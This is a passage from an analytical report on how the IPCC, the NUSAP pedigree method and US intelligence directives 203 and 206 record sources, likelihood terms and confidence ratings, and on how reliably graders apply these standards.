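The chapter discusses four lines of evidence: the physics of processes such as cloud formation, temperature records since the nineteenth century, traces of ancient climates, and statistical relationships that use observations to narrow the range of model results. It explains that the two ends of the range have different ratings because all four lines help to rule out a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but together they cannot rule out one above 5°C. The authors therefore had only medium confidence in the upper end.

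This explanation is specific enough for a critic to dispute, for example by arguing that the ancient climates do rule out 5°C. But it doesn't cover the number a planner would most want, the chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C. If the very likely range leaves out 5% at each end, that chance is 5%. "Medium confidence" means that this figure is less secure than the one at the lower end, but readers can't tell from it whether 8% or 15% would also have been plausible.

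### How readers understand the words

Most readers never open the chapter, so they have only the words to go by. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in several countries and languages to put numbers on the likelihood terms in IPCC sentences. Molina and Abadal report that the answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, so a reader who takes it to mean 70% sees a 30% chance that the event won't happen, instead of 10% at most.

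Kause and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, people agreed less about what a term means when they saw it in a sentence than when they saw it alone, perhaps because they adjust the probability they assign to it to fit their beliefs about the subject. People also disagree more about "likely" than about "unlikely". A table of definitions at the front of a report does little to reduce either kind of disagreement.

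Kause and colleagues conclude from Budescu's experiments that printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (90–100%)", makes interpretations more uniform and reduces the drift towards the middle. They recommend it for IPCC reports, as the InterAcademy Council did. It adds only a few characters to each finding, and the survey of IPCC experts suggests that authors would also benefit from the reminder.

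Authors cannot do the same for confidence levels, but some readers supply numbers themselves. In a 2021 guide to the sixth assessment, the news site Quartz explained "very high confidence" as "a 9 out of 10 chance" and "very low confidence" as a 1 in 10 chance, values the IPCC had dropped in 2010.

It can also be hard to tell which claim a confidence level applies to. *Medium confusion*, Future Earth's 2014 commentary on Working Group II's summary, discusses a sentence about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly. The sentence says that the warming needed to reach these thresholds remains uncertain, and that the risk of crossing them increases with temperature. It ends with "medium confidence", which could apply to the second claim or to both. Splitting the sentence in two and rating each claim separately would have made this clear.

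Readers cannot easily work out a missing rating. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from the sixth assessment that end in a confidence level, removed the level, and asked three college-educated volunteers without scientific training to guess it for a sample of 300. The volunteers were right 36.2% of the time. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 33%, because 100 of the 300 sentences had that rating. The volunteers could hardly tell low-confidence sentences from medium ones, giving them average ratings of 1.46 and 1.50 on a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high).

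AI models did somewhat better. In a follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that the best model they tested got 48.7% right from the sentence alone and 89.3% when it could search the web. They attribute the improvement to the evidence the model retrieved. But the sentences come from public reports, so the model may sometimes have found the original sentence with its rating.

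## NUSAP and the pedigree matrix

An IPCC rating covers a whole finding, which may depend on dozens of numbers of very different quality. In a 1990 book, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed attaching quality information to each number instead. Their notation, NUSAP, is named after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Funtowicz and Ravetz's *Indicators* applies it to a forecast by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, that the Earth would warm by 1.6–4.5°C over the next 40 years.

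| Part | What the author writes down | Warming forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number, with no more digits than the author can justify | 3 |
| Unit | The unit, with a date where one matters | °C, by 2030 |
| Spread | How far the value may vary | ±50% |
| Assessment | How reliable the number is | Low |
| Pedigree | Scores for how someone produced the number | (2, 2, 3, 1) |

The pedigree scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, record that the forecast came from a computational model with no established theory behind it (2), that the input data were mostly calculated (2), that other scientists largely accepted the result (3), and that the field was still embryonic (1). Funtowicz and Ravetz judged the number by its use and rated the assessment "low" because they thought even a more certain figure would have done little for policymakers, who knew too little about their options.

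### Why error bars are not enough

An error bar shows only the spread of results, not how close they are to the true value. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) compares results to a marksman's shots. If the gun's sight is faulty, the shots may land close together but far from the bullseye. Anyone can see this error on a target, but scientists usually cannot see the true value, so tightly clustered results may look accurate when they are not.

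Standard statistics starts from a probability distribution without assessing how well it is known. This works when there are many good measurements, but environmental policy often depends on a few scattered readings. Costanza and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who found that in assessments of chemical health risks, random variability is "simply swamped" by other uncertainties.

Funtowicz and Ravetz separate three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 498, 500 and 502 grams for the same bag of flour. This variation is *inexactness*, which NUSAP records under spread. If the scale also reads 10% too heavy, the result is *unreliable* in a way that repeated weighing will not reveal. People learn about this from experience with the scale and report it under assessment. *Ignorance* covers whatever nobody has thought of, such as the flour absorbing water on humid days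 without anyone noticing.

In the pedigree, authors record the state of the art in their field. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought authors could use this record to show where ignorance begins, although nobody can measure ignorance itself. For example, an author who reports using a computational model also tells readers that no well-tested theory was available.

### What the scores mean

A pedigree matrix defines each score for each criterion. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, gives this one for data on pollution emissions, here slightly shortened:

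| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the desired quantity | Controlled experiments, large samples of direct measurements | Best available practice in a well-established discipline | Comparison with independent measurements of the same variable over a long period |
| 3 | Good fit | Field data, uncontrolled experiments, small samples of direct measurements | Reliable method in an established discipline, or best practice in an immature one | Comparison with independent measurements of a closely related variable over a shorter period |
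| 2 | Well correlated, but a measure of something else | Modelled data, indirect measurements | Acceptable method, with limited consensus on its reliability | Comparison with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

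"Proxy" means how closely what researchers measured matches what they wanted to know. "Validation" means how far they could check the result against independent data. Experts score each column separately, so a number can get 4 for method and 0 for validation.

### Scoring one number

Paint gives off volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which pollute the air. The Netherlands calculates its yearly VOC emissions from paint using sales, imports and estimates of the amount of thinner that painters add. Its import statistics give only a total for all kinds of paint, so analysts have to assume an average VOC percentage for imported paint.

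Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, asked experts to discuss the weaknesses of each input and then score it. The assumed VOC percentage got 1 for proxy, 2 for empirical basis, 1.5 for method and 0 for validation. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives the *strength* of the input:

(1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) / 16 = 4.5 / 16 ≈ 0.28

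The amount of imported paint, which comes from official statistics, scored 3, 4, 4 and 2, for a strength of 13/16, or about 0.81.

The experts also gave a probability distribution for each input. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from these distributions and recalculated the emissions. In 95% of the results, total emissions for 1998 were within 15% of the average of 52,000 tonnes. The simulation also showed how much each input contributed to the variance of the total.

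The *diagnostic diagram* combines the two results. Its vertical axis shows an input's contribution to the variance, and its horizontal axis shows the input's strength, which decreases from left to right. Inputs in the top right corner are the most worrying because they are both weak and influential. A weak input near the bottom matters little, since even a large error in it would hardly change the answer. A strong input near the top may reflect real variation that more research would not remove.

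The assumed VOC percentage came out as the most problematic input. Thinner use by home painters had an even lower strength, 0.25, but mattered less to the total. A reader who saw only "52,000 tonnes, ±15%" would not know that an unvalidated assumption was one of the main sources of uncertainty.

The diagram can still miss a dangerous input, because its vertical axis depends on the same model that the experts are criticising. Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn that if scientists understand a process poorly, a better description of it might have much more influence on the result than the current one.

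### Carrying grades through a calculation

Costanza and colleagues went further and proposed rules for calculating the quality of combined estimates. They averaged an estimate's pedigree scores into a grade from 0 to 1 and used it as the assessment. A sum got the average of its terms' grades, weighted by the size of each term, and a product got the lowest grade among its factors. If two independent estimates nearly agreed, their average could get a grade up to 50% higher.

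They applied these rules to an earlier study of the economic value of wetlands in Louisiana. The study had estimated that value in two ways, by adding up what people would pay for each benefit and by inferring it from the solar energy that the wetlands capture.

| Element | Value per acre | Spread | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection | $170 a year | ±20% | 0.6 |
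| Option and existence value | $500 a year | ±50% | 0.2 |
| Total willingness to pay | $700 a year | ±40% | 0.3 |
| Estimate from energy | $700 a year | ±25% | 0.5 |
| Average of the two methods | $700 a year | ±30% | 0.6 |
| Present value of all future years | $15,000 | ±80% | 0.4 |

Option and existence value is what people would pay to keep the chance of using the wetlands later, or to know that they exist. It made up most of the willingness-to-pay total and lowered its grade to (170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) / 670 ≈ 0.3. Converting the yearly value to a present value required a discount rate, which was graded only 0.4. These two inputs were therefore good targets for further research.

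The rise to 0.6 in the fifth row is harder to justify. Costanza and colleagues argued that two independent methods were unlikely to reach $700 by chance. But $500 of the first total was option and existence value, whose data quality they had scored 0, the score for "pure guesses". The earlier study had published the energy estimate and left option and existence value as a question mark. Without the $500, the first method gives $170, about a quarter of the second, so the agreement that raised the grade depended on the weakest number in the table.

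Readers can find this problem because the paper prints every score and step, so the valuation is checkable by the definitions used here, even where it is wrong. They can also find a smaller problem in the shrimp estimate. Its scores of 3, 3 and 3 add up to 9 out of 12, or 0.75, but the paper gives its grade as 0.7 in one place and 0.6 in another.

### Dutch environmental assessments

Van der Sluijs and colleagues also tested the method on TIMER, an energy model with about 300 variables that helped produce emissions scenarios for the IPCC. Scoring all of them would have taken too long, so they first varied the inputs to see which most affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. Nineteen experts then scored 39 parameters, with theoretical understanding as a fifth criterion. Three parameters came close to the danger zone of the diagram: changes in the structure of the economy, the population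 scenario, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves by itself.

Their third case concerned the Dutch Environmental Outlook, a report in which the output of one model often becomes the input of the next. Here they scored assumptions instead of parameters, on a scale from 0 to 2. The criteria included whether other analysts would have made the same assumption and whether lack of time or money had influenced it. For a projection of how the growing season would lengthen, they found 23 assumptions, and workshop participants chose seven for scoring. The weakest links included the choice of climate model and the assumption that the economic scenarios suited the Netherlands.

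The Dutch agency adopted wider guidance on uncertainty in 2003, which included checklists for whole projects and had pedigree analysis as one of its tools. An online version produces a report of each session so that reviewers can trace the choices made. *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues, 2008) reports that the guidance had become a mandatory part of quality assurance, but that staff still did not use it fully in every project. It also reports that the agency's communication of uncertainty had improved, although two of the paper's five authors worked at the agency.

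### The European Food Safety Authority's trial

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, assessed NUSAP for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks. Their test case was chocolate made with Chinese milk powder containing melamine. EFSA had calculated that, in the worst case, European children who ate a lot of this chocolate could take in 269% of the tolerable daily amount of melamine.

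Seven experts scored the strength of three inputs to this figure. They scored the tolerable daily amount highest, followed by the melamine concentration in the powder and then the amount of chocolate children ate. They also thought chocolate consumption influenced the result more than the melamine concentration did, which made consumption the better target for research. Benford and colleagues call these results only indicative because the group had little time.

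Members of the working group also estimated how far each of the same inputs might be from its true value. One member could not put any limit on the error in the tolerable daily amount, and another could limit it in only one direction, even though this input had the best pedigree. The two results are compatible because a pedigree score compares how well established different numbers are and does not measure how wrong a number could be.

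Benford and colleagues concluded that NUSAP can help assessors decide which uncertainties to quantify, and can describe those they leave unquantified. NUSAP does not show the combined effect of several uncertainties, which EFSA prefers to express as a probability.

### Turning pedigree scores into variances

Some databases do convert pedigree scores into a measure of error. Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw materials to disposal, and its practitioners take thousands of figures from databases such as ecoinvent. As ecoinvent's *Uncertainties*, a help page for users, explains, data providers score each figure from 1 (best) to 5 on reliability, completeness, and how well it matches the time, place and technology in question. Each score corresponds to an additional variance. The database adds these five variances to a basic one, which reflects the fact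 that even perfect data fluctuate:

total variance = basic variance + the five additional variances

These are variances of the logarithm of the figure, because ecoinvent usually assumes a lognormal distribution, which rules out negative values. Suppose a factory uses 100 units of electricity and the basic variance is 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, and the 95% range runs from 100 divided by e<sup>0.2</sup> to 100 multiplied by it, or about 82–122. If poor reliability adds a variance of 0.03, the standard deviation doubles to 0.2 and the range widens to about 67–149. (The variances in this example are invented.)

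The main objection was that nobody had shown where the additional variances came from. In version 2 of the database, they rested on expert judgment with no documented empirical basis, according to Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013) in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*.

Ciroth, Muller and colleagues tried to supply the missing evidence from sources outside ecoinvent. They grouped data sets by the score each would get on an indicator, measured how much the figures in each group varied, and divided the result by the variation in the best-scoring group. For example, if the geometric standard deviation is 1.2 in the best-scoring group and 1.5 in another, the other group gets a factor of 1.25. They obtained factors for almost all the scores, but called the factors provisional and found that some score descriptions were ambiguous.

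Ciroth, Muller and Weidema (2012), in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, note that the formula for combining the variances is valid only for lognormally distributed data. Muller, Lesage and colleagues (2016) worked on extending the approach to other distributions in *The application of the pedigree approach to the distributions foreseen in ecoinvent*.

Converting pedigree scores into uncertainty factors has a more basic problem, which better factors do not remove. It merges unreliability with spread, which Funtowicz and Ravetz kept separate. The conversion widens the range but leaves its centre where it was. If the electricity figure comes from an older and less efficient factory, it is probably too high and should be lowered.

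### Do the scores hold up?

A score is of limited use if it depends on who gives it. The experts in the melamine exercise understood the four criteria differently, even though they belonged to the same working group. They could also read "influence" in two ways, as the effect of a small change in an input or as the effect of its whole plausible range. Another EFSA panel that tried NUSAP concluded that experts need training to overcome the ambiguous wording of the scales.

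Van der Sluijs and colleagues chose not to ask their experts for a consensus, because they regard disagreement as part of the uncertainty. They plotted the lowest and highest score for each criterion in a "kite diagram" so that readers can see the gap. But the diagram cannot show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about the meaning of "well correlated". A proper test of inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different people give the same document the same grade, would have raters score the same record without talking to each other. In the Dutch and EFSA workshops, the experts discussed each input before settling on their scores, so close agreement would partly reflect the discussion.

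Once the pedigree scores are fixed, everyone who adds them up gets the same total. This is an advantage over the IPCC's approach. When six EFSA assessors used a grid similar to the IPCC's on the melamine question, they all gave the same ratings for evidence and agreement, but four chose a higher confidence level than the other two.

The total is hard to interpret. The scores are ordinal, so 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0, but nobody has shown that these two steps are the same size. Suppose one input scores 4 and 0 on two criteria and another scores 2 and 2, so their totals are equal. If the top row were labelled 5 instead of 4, the order of the rows would be the same, but the first input would have the higher total.

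Adding scores also lets a good score make up for a bad one. In the paint study, the sales figures for two of the five sectors had a strength of 0.7 despite scoring 0 for validation. Using the lowest score would avoid this, but then eight of the twelve inputs would get 0 and the analysts could not rank them. Benford and colleagues object that taking the median has no theoretical basis either, though they accept the result as a relative measure. Costanza and colleagues warned that their grade was a "suggestive index, and not a measured quantity", but still carried it through a chain of calculations.

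The choice of criteria can matter as much as the scoring. NUSAP net, a website about the method, offers separate matrices for research results, environmental models, emissions data and radioactivity in milk. Different kinds of numbers fail in different ways, but each matrix also reflects a view of what makes a number good. In the matrix Funtowicz and Ravetz made for official statistics, definitions negotiated by interested parties score 4, while purely scientific ones score 3. Their matrix for research gives points for consensus among colleagues, so by their own account relativity would have counted as "embryonic" in 1905. How badly AI catastrophe estimates all scored would depend largely on whether their matrix included a validation column.

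Defenders reply that the discussion matters more than the total. Van der Sluijs and colleagues call the group discussion an essential part of the method because experts correct each other's blind spots. The paint study supports them, since its interviews identified five disputable assumptions, 15 sources of error and four possible sources of motivational bias, none of which can be read from the strength of 0.28.

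But a discussion helps only the people in the room unless someone writes it down. In the workshop format that Benford and colleagues describe, each expert records a reason beside every score. If the organisers publish those reasons, outsiders can dispute a particular score, regardless of how the scores are added up. Publishing only the totals doesn't allow this, and the method's defenders consider the totals its least valuable part.

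## US intelligence standards for sources and uncertainty

US intelligence analysts also have to write down the evidence and reasoning behind their judgments, but most of their readers need a security clearance to see the record. The current rules followed a mistaken estimate from October 2002, in which the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States went to war the next year, searched for the weapons and found none.

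An informant code-named Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq could make biological weapons in mobile factories. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts that the only US intelligence official who had met the informant raised doubts with the CIA about Curve Ball's credibility. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", but added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. With a compulsory note on each source's credibility, readers would have seen this doubt, though the manager's reply suggests that it might not have changed the decision to go to war.

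In 2004 Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, and called for regular reviews of their reports to check whether analysts had described the reliability of their sources, expressed uncertainty properly and separated evidence from assumptions. ODNI turned these criteria into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007 and revised it in January 2015. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) counts four standards in the law, eight in the 2007 directive and nine in the 2015 revision.

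Some scholars think the reform addressed the wrong problem. They blame politicians more than analysts for both failures, and they point out that good analysts already followed most of the standards. Both points may be right, but reviewers can enforce a written rule more easily than a habit.

### The nine standards

The table below lists the nine standards by the short names analysts use. The last column applies them to an invented report on whether a country will test a missile.

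| Standard | What analysts must do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | The satellite images are two days old; the informant has only second-hand knowledge |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood and explain what makes the judgment uncertain | A test is likely, but clouds have hidden the launch pad since Monday |
| Distinguishing | Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | Evidence: fuel trucks have arrived. Assumption: the fuel is for the missile |
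| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | The trucks may be taking part in a drill |
| Relevance | Explain what the judgment means for the reader | The missile would fly over a shipping lane |
| Logic | Put a clear main message first and acknowledge contrary evidence | The country has not yet warned ships to stay away |
| Consistency | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones | In March the agency called a test unlikely; the trucks changed its view |
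| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible and be clear about likelihood, timing and outcome | The test will take place by 30 June |
| Visual | Use images where they help | A map of the site |

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the revised text of the directive, says analysts must state an assumption when their argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. If the fuel in the example could also be for a nearby airfield, the report might add that a test by 30 June is unlikely in that case. A reader who knows that the airfield has just run out of fuel can then correct the forecast without asking the analysts.

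Where appropriate, analysts should also name indicators, observable signs that would change the judgment. In the example, a warning to shipping would raise the likelihood of a test. Naming indicators covers the grounds for revision, one of the eight fields in a full record. The IPCC leaves this field out.

Under the consistency standard, analysts should say when their agency's view has changed and whether new information or different reasoning is responsible, which the eight fields do not cover. A reader who sees a forecast rise from 30% to 60% can then tell why. Analysts should also avoid boilerplate and point out significant disagreements between agencies.

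Directive 203 has weaker requirements for documenting how analysts reach a likelihood. They have to explain its basis, but not the steps that led them to "likely" instead of "very likely".

### Endnotes and source summaries

A companion rule, Directive 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to add an endnote whenever a judgment, estimate, alternative explanation or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's producer, date and page, and a code or label that lets a reader with security clearance find it. Analysts should cite the most original source available, not a later report that repeats it.

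They must also supply a source descriptor, a short account of the factors that affect the source's credibility. The descriptor may cover the source's access to the facts, possible bias or motive, and the chance that somebody is using the source to deceive.

A source summary statement sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole, which sources matter most to the main judgments, and where sources support or contradict each other. It resembles the IPCC's traceable account. ODNI requires the endnotes but only "strongly encourages" the summary statement.

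Analysts may list further reading separately, but not solely to show how widely they searched. This keeps the notes short, but readers may not learn which known sources the analysts never opened.

Directive 206 tells agencies to remove the sourcing from reports they plan to release to the public. A colleague with the right clearance can therefore trace and check an estimate that the public has to take on trust. Agencies have good reason to protect informants, and AI companies may have similar reasons to protect unreleased models. But this arrangement works only if someone independent can see the full version.

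The retention rules suit short forecasts better than long ones. If a source may disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For reports with a stated time horizon, it must keep the source information until the horizon passes or for five years, whichever is shorter. An agency that made a ten-year forecast like Hubinger's could therefore discard its source information after five years.

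### Open sources and AI tools

In December 2024 ODNI issued a further standard on open sources, meaning information that anyone can find or buy. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a non-public 2017 document. The new standard is unclassified, so universities and companies can use it too. An ODNI adviser told GovCIO Media & Research that one private firm planned to model its own sourcing rules on it (*IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*).

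According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts who get data from a reseller must say who created it, where it is stored and what anyone has changed. If a source changes quickly and helped shape the conclusions, analysts must keep a copy for at least a year.

The standard also introduced rules for citing AI tools. Analysts must give enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed, because the same model can give different answers when the prompt or settings change. An analyst who cited one of AIRO's AI-generated disaster forecasts would need to give more than the project's name and the percentage.

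### Two meanings of "likely"

Directive 203 assigns a numerical range to each of seven likelihood terms. Each term has a synonym, such as "probable" for "likely", and analysts who mix the two sets must add a note that the terms mean the same. The IPCC uses several of the same words for different ranges.

| US term | US band | Same or nearest IPCC term | IPCC band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
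| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Extremely likely | 95–100% |

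The intelligence and IPCC ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66% and 80%. If an intelligence analyst and a climate scientist both call an event likely, the analyst may mean 56% and the scientist 98%. They may also use different words for the same probability. An intelligence report would call 60% "likely" and 85% "very likely", while an IPCC report would call them "about as likely as not" and "likely".

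The US probability bands meet only at their ends, while the IPCC's overlap, so a 90% probability counts as "likely" on the IPCC scale but not on the US scale.

The mismatch can be more serious for rare disasters. "Very unlikely" can mean almost 20% to a US analyst but no more than 10% to an IPCC author, so a 12% chance of human extinction would be "very unlikely" on the US scale and "unlikely" on the IPCC's. The US scale also has no term for risks below 1%, such as one in a thousand.

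Even a reader who knows both scales can compare estimates from the two fields only roughly unless the reports include their percentages. Directive 203 does not require reports to include them, but the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the US agencies' joint estimates, explains its terms in a text box in its reports.

### Confidence levels that nobody defined

Analysts who give both a likelihood and a confidence level must state them in separate sentences. For example, they may write "A test by 30 June is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because our only informant has second-hand knowledge," but not "We have moderate confidence that a test is likely."

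In June 2024, ODNI released a National Intelligence University paper on the origins of this rule, with information up to April 2019 (ODNI 2024). In the 1950s, analysts used confidence mainly to express the margin of error in figures such as Soviet production statistics. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a notation somewhat like NUSAP, with a percentage for the judgment and a letter for the quality of the sources, but later dropped it. The 2002 Iraq estimate included confidence levels without explaining them.

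After 2007, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low confidence levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior officials complained that they could not follow sentences containing both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts working on the President's daily briefing to put the two in separate sentences, and the 2015 directive extended this rule to all agencies.

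The new rule changed the layout but not the meaning. The 2015 text lists possible grounds for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic, but still does not define the difference between high and moderate confidence. According to the university's paper, agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018.

The paper also describes an apparent "default to 'moderate'" in most reports. It gives no count, so this is an impression. If it is correct, readers learn very little from the rating, because a report based on three good sources and a report based on one doubtful source would both be rated "moderate".

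The paper lays out four options:

- *Reinforce*: keep the three levels, define them once for every agency, and try out the new guidance before adopting it.
- *Refine*: keep the idea of confidence but rebuild it, since analysts borrowed it from statistics and now apply it to evidence that is mostly not statistical.
- *Replace*: find another way to express uncertainty.
- *Do nothing*.

The university's paper asks readers for their views on these options without choosing one. But its argument counts against the first option, because better definitions help only if the idea is sound, and the authors suspect it is not. They call one possible pairing, "almost certainly" with low confidence, nonsensical, which suggests the two ratings are less separate than the directive assumes.

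### Do graders agree?

Every year, ODNI evaluators also use the standards to grade a sample of finished reports from each agency, mostly on a four-point scale from poor to excellent. The grades are meaningful only if different evaluators would give similar ones.

Marcoci and colleagues tested this in 2018 with students from two London universities who had experience of marking schemes but not of intelligence work. They measured inter-rater reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the variation in marks comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, and anything higher excellent.

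In the first experiment, 41 students read the marking scheme and graded 27 reports, with three graders for each report. The reliability of the three graders' combined marks was 0.294. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes practising on a sample report in small groups, and reliability rose to 0.612.

This improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The second figure comes from only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.894. The students who graded the same report had also practised together, so they may have agreed because they had developed a reading of the standards that another group might not share.

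Reliability also depended on how the marks were added up. When Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, reliability in the first experiment fell from 0.294 to zero, although the graders' marks for each standard had not changed.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger test in which 15 people each graded the same 64 reports over four days. The graders trained together for two hours, then worked alone.

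| Number of graders | Reliability of their average mark | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 6 | 0.768 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

Marcoci and colleagues concluded that at least three people should grade each report. The figure for 15 graders does not mean that they agreed closely with one another. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If one grader has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* graders has a reliability of about *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For 15 graders this gives

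(15 × 0.366) / (1 + 14 × 0.366) = 5.49 / 6.12 ≈ 0.90

So a large panel can produce a stable average even when its members disagree a good deal. Grading the records behind AI catastrophe estimates would also require a panel, because one person's grade would depend almost as much on the grader as on the record.

All 15 graders were humanities graduates, many still working on doctorates, and none had used the standards before. The reports they graded were about four invented problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. Professional evaluators have more experience, but real reports are harder to judge, and Marcoci and colleagues could not say which difference would matter more. ODNI's own procedure is close to their advice, since two evaluators grade each report separately and discuss their grades before a third checks the result.

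When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the standard on images, the reliability for three graders rose from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly the gain from doubling the panel. The graders complained that the standards on sourcing and uncertainty each combined several qualities in a single mark, and some thought they were rewarding the presence of a feature more than its quality. Splitting these standards into separate questions might help. The consistency standard remains untested, because the invented problems had no earlier judgments for the reports to explain.

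### Do better grades mean better forecasts?

Graders can agree on a report's marks even when its forecast is wrong. Marcoci and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the case for Directive 203 depends on three assumptions: that different people apply the standards in the same way, that high marks reflect good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They found some support for the second, since the trained students' marks correlated at 0.614 with those of more experienced judges. Neither of their studies tested the third, and their review of earlier research found little evidence on it. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had already called the agencies' faith in this link "a massive institutional bet".

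Evidence on the methods analysts use to reduce bias is also limited. The 2018 paper cites a review of 12 such methods, which found credible research on only three and consistent success for only one.

Bishop writes that the standards have "steadily improved" the rigour of analysis. But the evidence is the grades ODNI and the agencies give their own reports, and these grades measure compliance with the standards. The article Bishop cites is also from 2011, so it doesn't cover later years.

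Researchers could directly test whether highly graded reports make better forecasts by having panels grade several hundred old reports with known outcomes. They could also check whether events that analysts called "likely" happened 55–80% of the time. The 2015 directive makes accuracy easier to measure because it requires analysts to use defined likelihood terms and says they should be clear about timing. Sherman Kent, a founder of US intelligence analysis, had thought it almost impossible to measure the accuracy of estimates.

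### Calls for reform in 2025 and 2026

The test would work only if analysts used the terms as the directive defines them. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who reports having written and edited thousands of assessments says that only "a tiny percentage" used the official scale. This is one person's recollection, and the article also says that analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are terms from the scale. Perhaps they use the words without thinking of the percentage ranges. If so, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 55–80% is reading it more precisely than the writer intended.

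The former analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The present scale rarely requires that precision, as five of its seven bands are between 10 and 25 points wide. Wider bands might be easier to use, but they would give readers less information. The proposed "possible" band would cover 30% to 50%.

Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts who use AI should record the data they gave the model, their prompts and their reasons for choosing that model. The 2024 standard on open sources covers some of this, but the writer wants such records to become part of the general standards and of the AI tools themselves.

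Neither proposal appears to have changed the directives so far. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directives 203 and 206 and the 2024 standard, with a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Intelligence Online's October 2026 article *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* reported that Trent Maul, who runs analysis at ODNI, was gaining authority while the office's relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense. ODNI would need the agencies' cooperation to put new definitions into practice, since they continued to interpret confidence levels in their own ways after both 2007 and 2015.

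## Whether a probability needs a confidence rating beside it

IPCC authors and US intelligence analysts both attach confidence ratings to some of their probabilities, and both have struggled to explain what the rating adds. The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary countries. According to the paper, analysts could sensibly write that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this judgment, but it would be nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and that they have low confidence.

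### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, the number already covers everything the analysts are unsure about. "Almost certainly" means 95–99% on the US scale. If analysts say an invasion will almost certainly happen, they leave at most a 5% chance that it won't, and that 5% has to include the possibility that an informant made up the plan.

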